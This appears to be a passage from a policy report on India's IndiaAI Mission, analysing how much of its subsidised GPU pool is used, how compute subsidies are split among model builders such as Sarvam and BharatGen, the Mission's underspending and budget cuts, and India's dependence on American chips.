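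IMPRI classes BharatGen's ₹989 crore award as a subsidy for computing. If the state pays the full price and BharatGen gets the same hourly rate as Sarvam, the award would buy about 72 million GPU-hours, four times Sarvam's allotment. It would account for three quarters of the ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies that the Mission had allocated by May 2026. That supports the explanation that a few model builders receive most of the subsidy, while most of the approved projects share a small remainder.

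Gnani.ai's Vachana system is a set of voice tools for Indian languages. The government's July list also included a speech-to-speech model, which answers spoken questions aloud. Many voice assistants turn speech into text, pass the text to a language model and read out the reply. A single model can be faster and can preserve tone, which the text leaves out. Such a model could be very useful for people who can't read or type easily.

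Avataar AI is developing a model that generates video. Independent test results for all three organisations' models are hard to find, so their quality can't be compared with that of Sarvam's. The lack of results for BharatGen matters most because so much public money is involved.

### The smaller projects

The government publishes much more about how many projects it has approved than about what they have produced. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* gives the best available totals for the Mission's applications work. Twelve national hackathons had produced 62 prototypes, and 20 AI tools were in use.

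It isn't clear how many of these tools and prototypes needed the pool. A hackathon team can build a prototype on a laptop or with a commercial AI service, and some of the 20 tools may have begun as entries in the Mission's separate competitions for public-service applications. The figures also don't show that a third of the prototypes became finished products, because the tools and prototypes may have come from different programmes.

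The Press Information Bureau says AI applications are helping farmers make decisions and doctors diagnose disease early. Some probably are. Measuring how much they help would require comparing, for example, the harvests of farmers who used a tool with those of similar farmers who didn't. No such result seems to be public for any project that used the pool, partly because the portal opened only in March 2025 and a careful trial in farming or medicine can take years. But the government could already publish a list of what each completed project made.

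### The dispute over Chinese models

In mid-November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other businesses and charges by the token. Customers can choose Sarvam 105B or one of several foreign models. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) listed Google's Gemma 4 and four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. These are open-weight models, so Sarvam can download them and run them on GPUs in India.

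Many people online objected because Sarvam had presented itself as a champion of India's independence in AI and was one of the first startups to receive subsidised GPUs, but was now selling access to Chinese models. Some critics also suspected that taxpayers were paying for the new service. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard.

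Kumar replied that Token Factory runs on GPUs that Sarvam obtained with private money, and that the company had used its subsidised GPUs to train its own models. He added that the subsidy had gone to the cloud provider, not to Sarvam, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). The pool does pay providers this way, but this is a weak defence because the subsidy still reduced Sarvam's costs. His claim that the subsidised allotment ended in March 2026, eight months before the launch, is a stronger one.

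The founders also argued that the service helps India because selling tokens brings in money for building models, and businesses can use DeepSeek without sending their data abroad. Raghavan said that Indians would otherwise give up both money and data to use AI. Running DeepSeek on Sarvam's servers reasonably addresses the fear that data will leak to China, because a downloaded model doesn't have to send anything to the company that made it. Users may still get answers that reflect Chinese censorship or other choices made in training.

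On 25 November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that he saw no contradiction between Sarvam's Mission-supported work on models and its commercial services. The government denied that Sarvam had misused the Mission's help, which was for developing Indian models, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). But Krishnan relied on information from Sarvam and doesn't seem to have ordered an independent check. The government also had an interest in the outcome, because its debentures would give it a share in the company.

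On the evidence so far, the accusation of misuse is weak. Sarvam published the two models it trained with the subsidised GPUs, and the Mission's support doesn't appear to have barred it from selling other companies' models afterwards. The more serious worry is that Sarvam may gradually become a hosting company with some models of its own if most customers prefer DeepSeek's models. Running those is cheaper and less risky than trying to train a better one. Kumar told Bloomberg that "we continue to build AI models for India".

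In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a publicly supported company should answer for the technology it was expected to develop, but they blame government policy more than Sarvam. They argue that India has picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry those companies need, and that Sarvam turned to Chinese models as a result.

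## How much of the pool is being used?

In early 2026, approved users were running 7,418 of the pool's GPUs, about 22% of the number providers had committed. The figure comes from a letter IndiaAI sent to the providers, which The Economic Times described in March 2026. It is the most detailed figure available, but IndiaAI has not published the letter, and other counts from the same winter are two or three times as high.

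### Four counts from one winter

According to veda.ng's summary of the newspaper's report on the letter, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of those to users, and the users were running 7,418. Of the 25,681 unused GPUs, IndiaAI had not assigned 20,461, or about four fifths, and the other 5,220 had users who weren't running them.

Two other organisations have published higher figures. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, took its figure from the compute portal in November 2025. The Takshashila Institution published its figure in February 2026 without naming a source.

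| When | GPUs | Description | Share of the total at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 22,754 | "Allocated", on the compute portal | About 66% of 34,381 |
| February 2026 | 15,114 | "In use", according to Takshashila | About 38% of 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 12,638 | Assigned, according to the letter | 38% of 33,099 |
| March 2026 | 7,418 | Utilised, according to the letter | 22% of 33,099 |

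The sources probably counted different things, which would explain why the table appears to show use collapsing over four months. IndiaAI's list of users has a separate row for each allotment, with the number of GPUs and the length of the project, so the portal's total probably adds up every allotment since the start, including those that had ended. If three teams rented the same chip one after another, it would count three times.

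The subsidy figures support this reading. In November the portal showed ₹439.63 crore in subsidies, or about ₹1.93 lakh for each allocated GPU. If every chip was an H100 at ₹139 an hour and the state paid 40%, that would subsidise about 3,500 hours per GPU, or just under five months of continuous use. Many of the allotments from spring 2025 would have run out by November.

Some allotments were far shorter. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a 2025 news report reposted on an online forum, describes a researcher whose entire bill for an A100 was ₹284, enough for an hour or two. In a running total, that A100 counts as one GPU, the same as each of the 4,096 H100s that Sarvam had for six months.

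Takshashila's figure of 15,114 is harder to trace. Its count of "just over 300" users is close to the 305 that veda.ng got by adding up the categories in a parliamentary reply that month, so Takshashila may have taken both numbers from official lists. The 15,114 could be the allotments that were still open in February. If so, it is fairly close to the letter's 12,638 assigned GPUs, which would be a better comparison than the 7,418 that users were running.

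Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* put use at "only a fifth", and other outlets have written that more than three quarters of the GPUs sit unused. These figures all come from the same article about the same letter, so they don't corroborate each other.

Sarvam may account for more than half of the 7,418 GPUs, since its co-founder says its allotment ended only in March 2026, the month the newspaper described the letter. If that figure includes all 4,096 of Sarvam's chips, all other users were running 3,322 GPUs between them, a tenth of what providers had committed. Use would then have dropped sharply when Sarvam finished, unless BharatGen or another model builder had started a large run by then. MeitY has not published a later count.

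### A check in GPU-hours

The government has published one figure that allows a check on usage without the letter. By July 2026, the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. That is 2.8% of the roughly 335 million GPU-hours that all 38,231 GPUs would provide if they ran every hour of the year (38,231 × 8,760). The sanctioned hours would keep about 1,060 GPUs busy for one year, or about 770 for the whole period since the portal opened.

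This is much lower than even the letter's 22%. If the letter's 7,418 GPUs ran around the clock, they would use 93.18 lakh hours in 52 days. The two figures almost certainly cover different users.

The official total probably leaves out the companies building foundation models, since Sarvam's 17.9 million GPU-hours alone are nearly twice that total. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* also lists the model proposals separately from the projects with sanctioned hours. The portal's subsidy list does include model builders, and Sarvam accounts for nearly ₹99 crore of the ₹111 crore in the forum copy.

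The 2.8% is therefore roughly the share of one year's capacity that the government has approved for startups, students, researchers, public bodies and everyone else except the model builders. It is not the utilisation rate of the whole pool. The government presented the pool largely as a way to give such users access to computing, and this is all it approved for them in more than a year. They may have used less, since a sanctioned hour is only permission to rent.

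Adding the two largest model builders raises the share a great deal:

| Who is included | Million GPU-hours | Share of one year's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The 237 projects | 9.3 | 2.8% |
| The projects and Sarvam | 27.3 | 8% |
| The projects, Sarvam and BharatGen | About 99 | About 30% |

The last row includes an estimate of about 72 million hours for BharatGen. BharatGen may spread those hours over several years, which would reduce its share in any one year. Counting the other model builders would increase the total.

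Estimating use from the subsidies gives a wider range. The portal's ₹1,325.87 crore would buy about 95 million H100-hours if the state paid the whole bill at ₹139 an hour, or about 240 million if it paid 40%. That is 28% to 71% of a year's capacity, which is consistent with the letter but also with a considerably busier pool.

IndiaAI must already have the exact usage figure, because it pays the subsidy only on services that people have used. A monthly total of billed GPU-hours, with the model builders listed separately, would measure usage better than any of the counts above.

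### Why so few GPUs were in use

The Economic Times blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money, according to Telecomlive. Others have pointed to the types of chip, short leases and a lack of demand. Given the published numbers, some of these cannot be the main cause.

Late installation makes the utilisation rate look too low, but it doesn't explain why so few GPUs were in use. Providers had installed about 17,300 by June 2025, according to Outlook Business, more than twice as many as users were running the following March. If providers had installed no more in those nine months, 43% of installed GPUs would have been in use. They had surely installed more, so the real rate was between 22% and 43%.

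Slow approval fits the letter better, since most of the unused chips had no assigned user. Approval may also be slower for startups than IndiaAI's published answers suggest. IndiaAI describes requests below 5,000 GPU-hours as automatic, but the Centre for Society and Policy, citing the portal's end-user policy, found that this applies only to unsubsidised requests from senior researchers and IndiaAI fellows. Startups need clearance from a MeitY centre, and anyone who wants a subsidy, however small, must go through the committee, which judges the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience.

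Even so, the wait accounts for almost none of the idle time, because a queue delays work without cancelling it. If the committee approves three projects a week and each waits six weeks, 18 projects are waiting at any time. At the average size of 39,300 GPU-hours, they would use about 700,000 GPU-hours in total, or 0.2% of the pool's yearly capacity.

Approval matters much more if it deters people from applying, or if the committee rejects most applications. MeitY doesn't publish the number of applications or refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether either is happening. The committee has been approving about 150 projects a year, and would have to approve about 4,300 average projects a year to fill half the pool.

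Cost is a plausible reason why 5,220 of the GPUs IndiaAI had assigned were not running. An average project on H100s would cost the user about ₹36 lakh after the full subsidy. For a startup that only just meets the ₹50 lakh revenue requirement, that is more than 70% of a year's revenue. Some founders probably won approval for more computing than they could afford. But assigned GPUs can also be idle because users have 30 days to start, or because a team that has reserved a server for a month is still fixing its code.

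Price also affects who applies. Many of the pool's intended startups use Microsoft, Amazon or Google instead because their venture funding comes with cloud credits, according to The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn’t*. Even at ₹92 an hour, an H100 from the pool can't easily compete with free credits that also come with a large cloud company's software tools and support.

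The wrong mix of chips is the weakest explanation for the low usage. Excluding later additions, the provider table on IndiaAI's portal lists about 22,400 H100s and H200s, three times as many as all the GPUs in use. Even if users had rented nothing else, two thirds of these chips, the most useful on the list, would have been unused. The mix could become a bigger problem because the table now includes 5,548 Google TPUs, 12% of the total, and code written for Nvidia chips usually needs changes before it runs on a TPU. Providers added most of the TPUs after March.

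Short leases could be a bigger problem than the debate suggests. More than 60% of the startups requesting access want GPUs for inference, Abhijeet Kate of digiCloud Solutions told Singh, and about a quarter of demand is for fine-tuning. Training still uses around 80% of the hours. A company that runs a chatbot needs GPUs every day for as long as it has customers, so a week-long lease is useless to it, and even a six-month project without guaranteed renewal is a risk. Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE also raised reliability, citing past failures at AIRAWAT, the state's own AI computer, and arguing that researchers need service guarantees they can plan around.

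If Kate is right, the pool is a poor fit for its most common applicants, which would help explain why the smaller projects use so few hours. But his figures are one consultant's estimates, and the portal does offer 12-month reservations.

Weak demand is the best-supported explanation, because it also appears outside the pool. E2E Networks sells GPU time to ordinary customers without a committee or a monthly deadline, yet by around April 2026 its utilisation had fallen sharply over recent quarters, according to The Ken. This suggests that the pool's rules are not the whole problem. The same article called a plan by Neysa, another Indian cloud company, to source about 20,000 Nvidia GPUs a risky bet in a market without enough demand. Neysa had raised $1.2 billion, half of it debt.

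The most likely explanation is that few eligible Indian users wanted large amounts of computing in early 2026, and that the pool's terms discouraged some of those who did. A few model builders could each use thousands of GPUs, but the government had chosen only 12 of them by February 2026.

### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

In October 2026, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Two weeks later, the same newspaper reported the waits of three to six months at Juspay and other companies. Juspay had gone from a profit of ₹62 crore to a loss of ₹90 crore in 2025–26 as it spent more on AI infrastructure and expansion abroad. Its chief operating officer, Sheetal Lalwani, said he wished he could spend more on GPUs.

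Part of the answer is that Juspay probably doesn't qualify for the pool as a startup, and some of the other companies wanted to buy chips, not rent them. Those buyers also faced uncertain prices. Gokul N A, founder of the robotics company CynLr, told the newspaper that prices for industrial chips sometimes doubled or tripled.

Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures said that a three-year commitment is the better way to secure capacity, but that startups can't forecast their needs that far ahead. Unlike large companies, they usually can't sign such a contract. They may be eligible for the pool, but then they face the application process and uncertain renewal.

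The market had also changed since the letter. H100 rents rose by about a fifth in the month to early September 2026, so chips that had no customers in March might have had some by autumn. Some of the pool's GPUs, such as those resold from Google and Amazon, may have had outside customers all along, who would not have been included in the letter's count.

But this can't be true of all the chips, because the official said the industry had asked for permission to sell GPU capacity globally. That suggests that the tender terms reserved at least some chips for approved users, or that the providers thought they did. If so, the government created part of the surplus, since providers held GPUs for applicants who didn't come while companies outside the scheme queued for the same kind of hardware.

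### Selling abroad and buying in advance

In October, officials told Business Standard about two government responses. The government is likely to encourage providers to rent GPUs to anyone in the world at commercial rates, and it has changed the terms of the latest bidding round so that it buys five years of GPU time from the winners.

Selling abroad costs the taxpayer nothing and should help the providers. The official presented it as a way to keep them profitable until Indian demand picks up. But it could leave approved users short of GPUs. In October an H100 rented for ₹266 an hour on the open market, compared with ₹153 in the pool, so providers have little reason to keep chips free for approved users unless they have to. A startup that waits six weeks for the committee could find that a foreign company has taken the GPUs for a year. Officials have not said whether approved users would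 have priority, or whether a GPU leased to a company in Singapore would still count towards India's total.

The advance purchase is a much bigger change, because it would shift the cost of idle chips from the providers to the government. In the new round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government would buy the time first and allocate it as applicants come forward, paying providers even for hours that nobody uses.

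In a rough calculation, 10,000 GPUs running for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost ₹5,037 crore at the average L1 rate of ₹115 per GPU-hour. The table is based on the assumptions that the government buys all of those hours and that users still pay 60% of the price of the hours they use.

| Share of hours used | State's cost under the old terms | State's cost if it buys in advance |
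|---|---|---|
| 100% | ₹2,015 crore | ₹2,015 crore |
| 50% | ₹1,007 crore | ₹3,526 crore |
| 22% | ₹443 crore | ₹4,372 crore |
| 0% | ₹0 | ₹5,037 crore |

The two systems cost the same if users take every hour. When use is low, the government saves money under the old terms but pays more per hour used under the new ones. At the 22% usage rate in the letter, it would spend about ₹450 for each hour used, which is more than E2E's ordinary list price for an H100, and the user would pay on top of that.

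The bill would also be too large for the Mission as it stands. The whole computing pillar has a budget of ₹4,563.36 crore, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024). The official gave example hourly rates of ₹57 for Intel's Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for AMD's MI300X, which would put the total between about ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,360 crore. The government will presumably get a discount for such a long contract, and it may buy only part of each GPU's time; the official did not say how much. The contracts would also run until at least late 2031, but the Cabinet approved the Mission in 2024 for five years.

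There are decent arguments for buying in advance. Providers recover the price of their chips slowly at the pool's rates, and a guaranteed income would help them find investors, which is the reason the official gave. The state could offer startups longer leases, and it would pay a fixed price even if rents kept rising, as they did in 2026.

The Centre for Society and Policy recommended something similar in a July brief, including replacing one-off subsidies with "anchor tenancy", in which the state commits to being a provider's main customer. Amazon's cloud division supported the project behind the brief, and some of the pool's providers resell Amazon's computing, so the advice isn't entirely impartial.

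Guaranteeing demand would be risky for the government, whose own official had just said there wasn't enough of it. Chips also age quickly. A GPU that is attractive in 2026 may be unwanted by 2031, even for free, when the state would still be paying the 2026 price. A smaller purchase, based on the hours users have run so far, would give providers some security at much less risk.

### Plans for a much larger pool

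The government has kept raising its targets despite low use. In February 2026, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs. The Takshashila Institution put the planned increase at 25,000, mostly Nvidia B200s, and said the pool was already heavily underused. By July, the target was 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year, according to Outlook Respawn. That month, Vaishnaw told industry leaders in Hyderabad that India would add computing capacity, but gave no number, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

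Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, went further in the same week that The Economic Times described the letter. *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported on 6 March that he thought India might need up to 200,000 GPUs as AI spread to millions of users.

Singh's forecast is consistent with the letter, because he was talking about the future and the whole country. Inference grows with the number of users, and new GPUs take months to arrive, so it would be a mistake to wait until the pool is full before ordering more. But his argument is for more GPUs in India, not necessarily for more in a subsidised pool. A bank or phone company that serves millions of people can rent from a commercial cloud. Business Standard reported that Yotta was preparing to order 95,000 GPUs for its own business, more than twice the number in the entire pool.

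The pool will almost certainly not reach its target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The provider table lists 45,081 chips, and the new round would add 10,000. If the pool did reach 100,000 with the same number in use as in the letter, utilisation would be 7%.

IndiaAI doesn't seem to have announced winners for the 10,000-GPU round by early December. This may be the fourth round, in which nine companies passed the technical stage and Yotta alone offered 17,000 chips, or a later one. The October price list includes Nvidia's B300, which none of the companies in the provider table had offered, so IndiaAI has probably opened at least some of the fourth round's price bids. But on 12 October, the official who explained the five-year purchase still said the government "will onboard" the 10,000 GPUs.

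## How much of the ₹10,372 crore has been spent?

By 9 February 2026, almost two years after the Cabinet approved the five-year Mission, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the budget. MeitY gave the figure in an annex to a reply to the Rajya Sabha on 13 February, which veda.ng has summarised. No later figure seems to be public.

### How the government divided the money

The ₹10,372 crore is a ceiling on five years of spending. Parliament votes the actual money one year at a time, and the Mission can't draw on the rest. MeitY gave the Lok Sabha the same planned split in March 2026 as it had given the Rajya Sabha a month earlier:

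| Pillar | Planned spending (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (fellowships and laboratories) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
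| **Total** | **10,371.92** | |

The government has set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies as for safety research.

MeitY does not seem to have published its spending on each pillar. Rajya Sabha member Rajani Ashokrao Patil asked in December 2024 how much each pillar had used. In March 2026 Lok Sabha member K. Eswarasamy asked for the sums approved for each year and each component, and MeitY replied with the five-year split above. In August 2026 veda.ng still listed spending by pillar among the things it could not verify.

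The gap between the Mission's targets and its progress gives some idea of where money has not yet been spent. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it planned to set up 570 laboratories, 120 of them in 2025–26. By March 2026 it had set up 27 and chosen sites or hosts for the other 543. It also planned to finance 1,050 startups, which works out at about ₹1.85 crore each. The only startup support veda.ng could identify was a programme in Europe for ten companies.

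The government says it supports 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral scholars, but these are more likely to be places the Mission plans to fund than students it is already paying for. The figures exactly match the targets for the whole scheme, and the target for 2025–26 was only 400 undergraduates, 500 postgraduates and 100 doctoral students.

### What the Mission has spent each year

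India's financial year runs from April to March. The government sets a budget estimate for each scheme before the year starts and a revised estimate during it, once officials can see how fast the money is going out. The committee's report gives both for the Mission, along with what MeitY had asked for and what it spent:

| Financial year | Requested | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
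| 2024–25 | ₹551.75 crore | ₹551.75 crore | ₹173 crore | ₹19.24 crore |
| 2025–26 | ₹2,000 crore | ₹2,000 crore | ₹800 crore | ₹256.86 crore by 31 December |
| 2026–27 | ₹2,000 crore | ₹1,000 crore | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The Mission spent 3.5% of its original budget in its first full year and 13% in the first nine months of its second. By the end of December 2025, it had spent 32% of its revised estimate, while the ministry as a whole had spent 64% of its own.

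The Rajya Sabha annex gives slightly higher figures of ₹21.79 crore for 2024–25 and ₹379.15 crore for 2025–26 up to 9 February. These are the sums IndiaAI received, whereas the committee's table shows expenditure. The ₹2.55 crore difference in 2024–25 is probably money IndiaAI didn't use, since unspent grants return to the government's main account at the end of the year.

The two figures for 2025–26 differ at least partly because they run to different dates. If they measure roughly the same thing, the Mission spent ₹122 crore in the 40 days after 31 December, more than three times its daily rate up to then. Some of this may have gone to the AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February. MeitY told the committee that the summit had affected the Mission's spending.

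Agencies also don't always spend the money they receive. On 3 February 2026, the agencies that carry out MeitY's schemes had not yet spent ₹2,987 crore of that year's grants. The ministry did not say how much of this belonged to IndiaAI.

*Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), a study for the think tank PRS Legislative Research, found that the Mission had used less than 50% of its allocations since it began. The actual share is probably even lower, because the study counts the full ₹800 crore revised estimate for 2025–26 as spent. To reach that amount, the Mission would have had to spend ₹543 crore between January and March, about twice as much as in the previous nine months. The final figure should appear in February 2027, when the government presents its next budget.

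### Why 38,000 GPUs have cost the state so little

At AceCloud's price of ₹28 lakh to ₹40 lakh for an H100, buying 38,231 of them would have cost the government between ₹10,700 crore and ₹15,300 crore, not including buildings or electricity. Even the lower figure is more than the Mission's entire outlay.

The government pays only part of the cost of the GPU hours that approved users run, so the Mission could reach almost four times its target of 10,000 GPUs while spending less than 4% of its budget. Spending on computing was low partly because of this design and partly because few GPUs were in use.

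Reports of much larger subsidies seem to contradict the low spending. In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution wrote that the computing pillar had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore, with more than 85% going to Indian AI models. That is nearly three times what IndiaAI had received for all seven pillars. Business Today (2025) had reported awards of about ₹1,500 crore in September 2025, and the compute portal showed ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies by May 2026.

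These must be mostly sums that the government had approved but not yet paid. IndiaAI pays an approved subsidy as the user runs the GPUs, which may take years for an award as large as BharatGen's. Outlook Business also described an earlier figure of ₹111.85 crore as disbursed, but that too was probably mostly approved rather than paid, since Sarvam's award made up most of it.

Sarvam's computing may be the largest single item the Mission has paid for so far. If IndiaAI had paid the ₹98.68 crore subsidy in full by February 2026, that payment would account for a quarter of all the money IndiaAI had received. If the state covered Sarvam's whole bill of ₹246.72 crore, the share would be about three fifths.

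Subsidies for smaller users have cost very little. By Takshashila's split, everyone except the model builders was approved for at most ₹165 crore in subsidies. The GPU-hours the government had sanctioned for 237 projects by August 2026 suggest a lower figure of about ₹43 crore, less than 1% of the computing pillar's budget.

### What it would cost to subsidise the whole pool

If users took every available hour, the pool's 38,231 GPUs would supply about 335 million GPU-hours a year. At the average L1 rate of ₹115, those hours would cost ₹3,851 crore, of which the state would pay 40%, or about ₹1,540 crore. The computing pillar's ₹4,563 crore would cover the state's share for just under three years.

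Three years is close to the most the money could buy at full use, because two of the assumptions favour the government. The first is a price of ₹115, although the average on-demand rate, weighted by the number of each chip, is ₹169. The second is that the government pays a 40% share, although companies building foundation models can reportedly get 100%. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

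| Assumption | State's cost for one year of full use | How long the computing pillar would last |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of ₹115 | ₹1,541 crore | 3.0 years |
| 40% of ₹169 | ₹2,264 crore | 2.0 years |
| Half the hours at 40% of ₹115, half at 100% | ₹2,696 crore | 1.7 years |
| 100% of ₹115 | ₹3,851 crore | 1.2 years |

The third row may be the most realistic, because model builders would probably use much of a busy pool. The foundation-model pillar might cover some of their bill instead, which would make the computing money last longer. MeitY hasn't published how it divides these costs.

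The computing pillar may also have to pay for hardware. The targets MeitY gave the committee include a "sovereign" computing facility with 3,000 GPUs, in addition to the chips that companies rent out. At AceCloud's price for an H100, the chips alone would cost ₹840 crore to ₹1,200 crore. If the pillar paid for them, the three years in the first row would fall to between 2.2 and 2.4 years.

At the 22% usage given in IndiaAI's letter to providers, the annual figure in the first row would fall from ₹1,541 crore to about ₹340 crore, and the pillar's five-year budget would last more than 13 years. The budget is therefore ample for the pool at early 2026 usage.

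The annual budget is much tighter than the Cabinet's ceiling. If computing gets its planned 44% of the ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, it will have ₹440 crore, enough for a 40% subsidy on about 96 million GPU-hours, or 29% of what the pool can supply. Even if the Mission spent nothing on its other six pillars, the full ₹1,000 crore would cover only 65%. The government would have to vote more money to subsidise the whole pool this year, though the ceiling leaves plenty of room for that.

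The awards to model builders could cause the same problem sooner. By May 2026 the government had approved more in computing subsidies than the Mission's budget for the year. This is manageable if BharatGen and the others spread their work over several years. If they all ran their GPUs at once, IndiaAI would have to ask for more money or delay some payments, and the providers have already complained about rising costs.

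### Why the finance ministry cut the budget

*Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending* (Das, 2026) attributed the halving of the Mission's budget to its low spending. MeitY's evidence to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology supports this. MeitY said that the finance ministry had cut the 2025–26 estimates because spending was low in the first two quarters, and that the finance ministry considers past spending when setting the next year's budget.

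The 2026–27 budget of ₹1,000 crore is half the Mission's original 2025–26 budget but 25% more than that year's revised estimate, as Menon shows. If the Mission spends all of it, it will have spent far more than in any previous year. MeitY told the committee that it would ask for more money at the revised-estimates stage if schemes needed it.

But the Mission does not seem to be one of MeitY's top priorities. When the committee asked which schemes MeitY had prioritised for 2026–27, the ministry named five, including semiconductors, electronic components and cyber security, and left out the IndiaAI Mission. The finance ministry gave the electronic-components scheme ₹1,500 crore, though MeitY had asked for only ₹100 crore.

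MeitY blamed the Mission's slow start on the time it had spent setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and said that work had "accelerated in recent months". This explains 2024–25 well, because the compute portal opened less than four weeks before that year ended, but it is much less convincing for 2025–26, when the portal was open all year. The more obvious reason, which MeitY did not mention, is that it pays for computing by the hour and users had taken few hours.

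Slow spending is common in the ministry's newer schemes. Its semiconductor programme spent 9% of its original budget in 2024–25, according to Menon, because companies get the money only after they have met certain conditions. The computing subsidy works in a similar way. Under both schemes, the government spends much less than it budgeted when companies and users act late or not at all.

### What the committee criticised

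The committee questioned MeitY's officials on 24 February 2026. Its chairman, Nishikant Dubey of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, asked them to explain the ministry's reduced allocations and "poor fund utilization". The committee presented its report to Parliament on 16 March, nine days before Prasada announced the 38,231 GPUs.

The committee noted that the Mission had spent only 32% of its revised estimate and had received half of what MeitY requested for the next year. It called MeitY's failure to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money for its overall work "a matter of concern". But the Mission's funding shortfall seems to have resulted from low spending rather than weak persuasion. The finance ministry had given the Mission the full ₹2,000 crore it asked for in 2025–26 and took most of it back when the money wasn't used. A better argument in the budget talks would not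 have helped much unless the Mission also found more to spend on.

Members also asked about delays in procuring the 10,000 GPUs that the government had promised, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). The question is strange because the pool already had 38,231 GPUs. Members may have expected the state to buy the chips, which it had not done, or they may have meant the 3,000-GPU state facility. The published minutes contain no answer.

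The committee's conclusions cite the high cost of hardware, delays in global supply chains, and the power and water that data centres need. These problems affect the companies that own the GPUs, but they don't explain why the Mission left money unspent, since the state wasn't paying for the hardware. The committee also advised MeitY to consult academics, environmentalists and budget experts, which is odd because the Mission had partly blamed its slow start on consultations.

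### Can the Mission spend the rest?

If the Mission spent the full ₹800 crore in 2025–26 and spends all of its ₹1,000 crore in 2026–27, its total spending will reach about ₹1,820 crore by March 2027. That would leave about ₹8,550 crore for the last two years, or almost ₹4,300 crore a year, more than four times the current budget. FutureSkills, which accounts for less than a tenth of the total budget, has eight years of funding. Unless the government extends the Mission or spends much faster, much of the money will very likely be unspent when the Mission's five years end in March 2029.

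Buying five years of GPU time in advance could raise the spending figures without necessarily giving startups any more computing, since the state would pay for the hours whether or not anyone used them.

*Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that AI infrastructure providers and advanced-technology companies wanted the government to double the Mission's outlay and support more ambitious projects. A senior official replied that MeitY had received no such proposal and wasn't considering one. The providers wanted more funding because they had bought GPUs that too few people were renting. But a bigger budget would have done little for them in 2025, when the Mission was spending so little of its existing one.

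## Does the pool make India less dependent on foreign suppliers?

The pool makes India less dependent on foreign cloud services, but not on foreign chips. Every chip on the compute portal's list comes from an American company: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google or Amazon. MeitY says on the Digital India website that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", almost certainly Taiwan. India also depends on the United States, which can block sales of these chips because its export rules cover chips that other countries make with American technology.

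### What India controls and what it doesn't

| Kind of control | Who has it | Does the pool secure it for India? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machines stand | Data centres in Indian cities | Yes |
| Who owns them | Private companies, with Google or Amazon behind about 35% of the chips | Partly |
| Who designs and makes the chips | American designers and mostly Taiwanese factories | No |
| Whose software runs them | Mostly Nvidia | No |
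| Who can cut off new supplies | The US government | No |

A foreign cloud company could quickly cut off an Indian AI developer that relies on its services, but it couldn't switch off a GPU that Yotta owns in Mumbai. In July 2025, for example, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

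This protection is weaker for the providers that resell Google's or Amazon's computing. The machines are in India, but an American company runs them and must obey American sanctions. Under a 2018 US law, American courts can also order such companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

The pool also depends on foreign software. Most of the pool's chips are Nvidia's, which most AI developers program through the company's own system, CUDA. The installed chips would keep working if Nvidia stopped sending updates, but developers would find it hard to switch to another maker's chips without changing their code.

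The pool is a reasonable buffer against a short interruption in chip supply. Under an export ban, the GPUs already in India would keep running, so a company in the middle of training a model could probably finish. But providers couldn't replace chips that failed or add faster ones, and if the ban lasted a few years, the pool would be badly out of date.

### The American limit on India's chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which countries can buy advanced chips without a licence. Its *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) moved India into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences.

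That status didn't protect India in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule divided the world into three tiers. The closest American allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. India was in the middle tier with most of the world, where each country had a limit on its chip imports.

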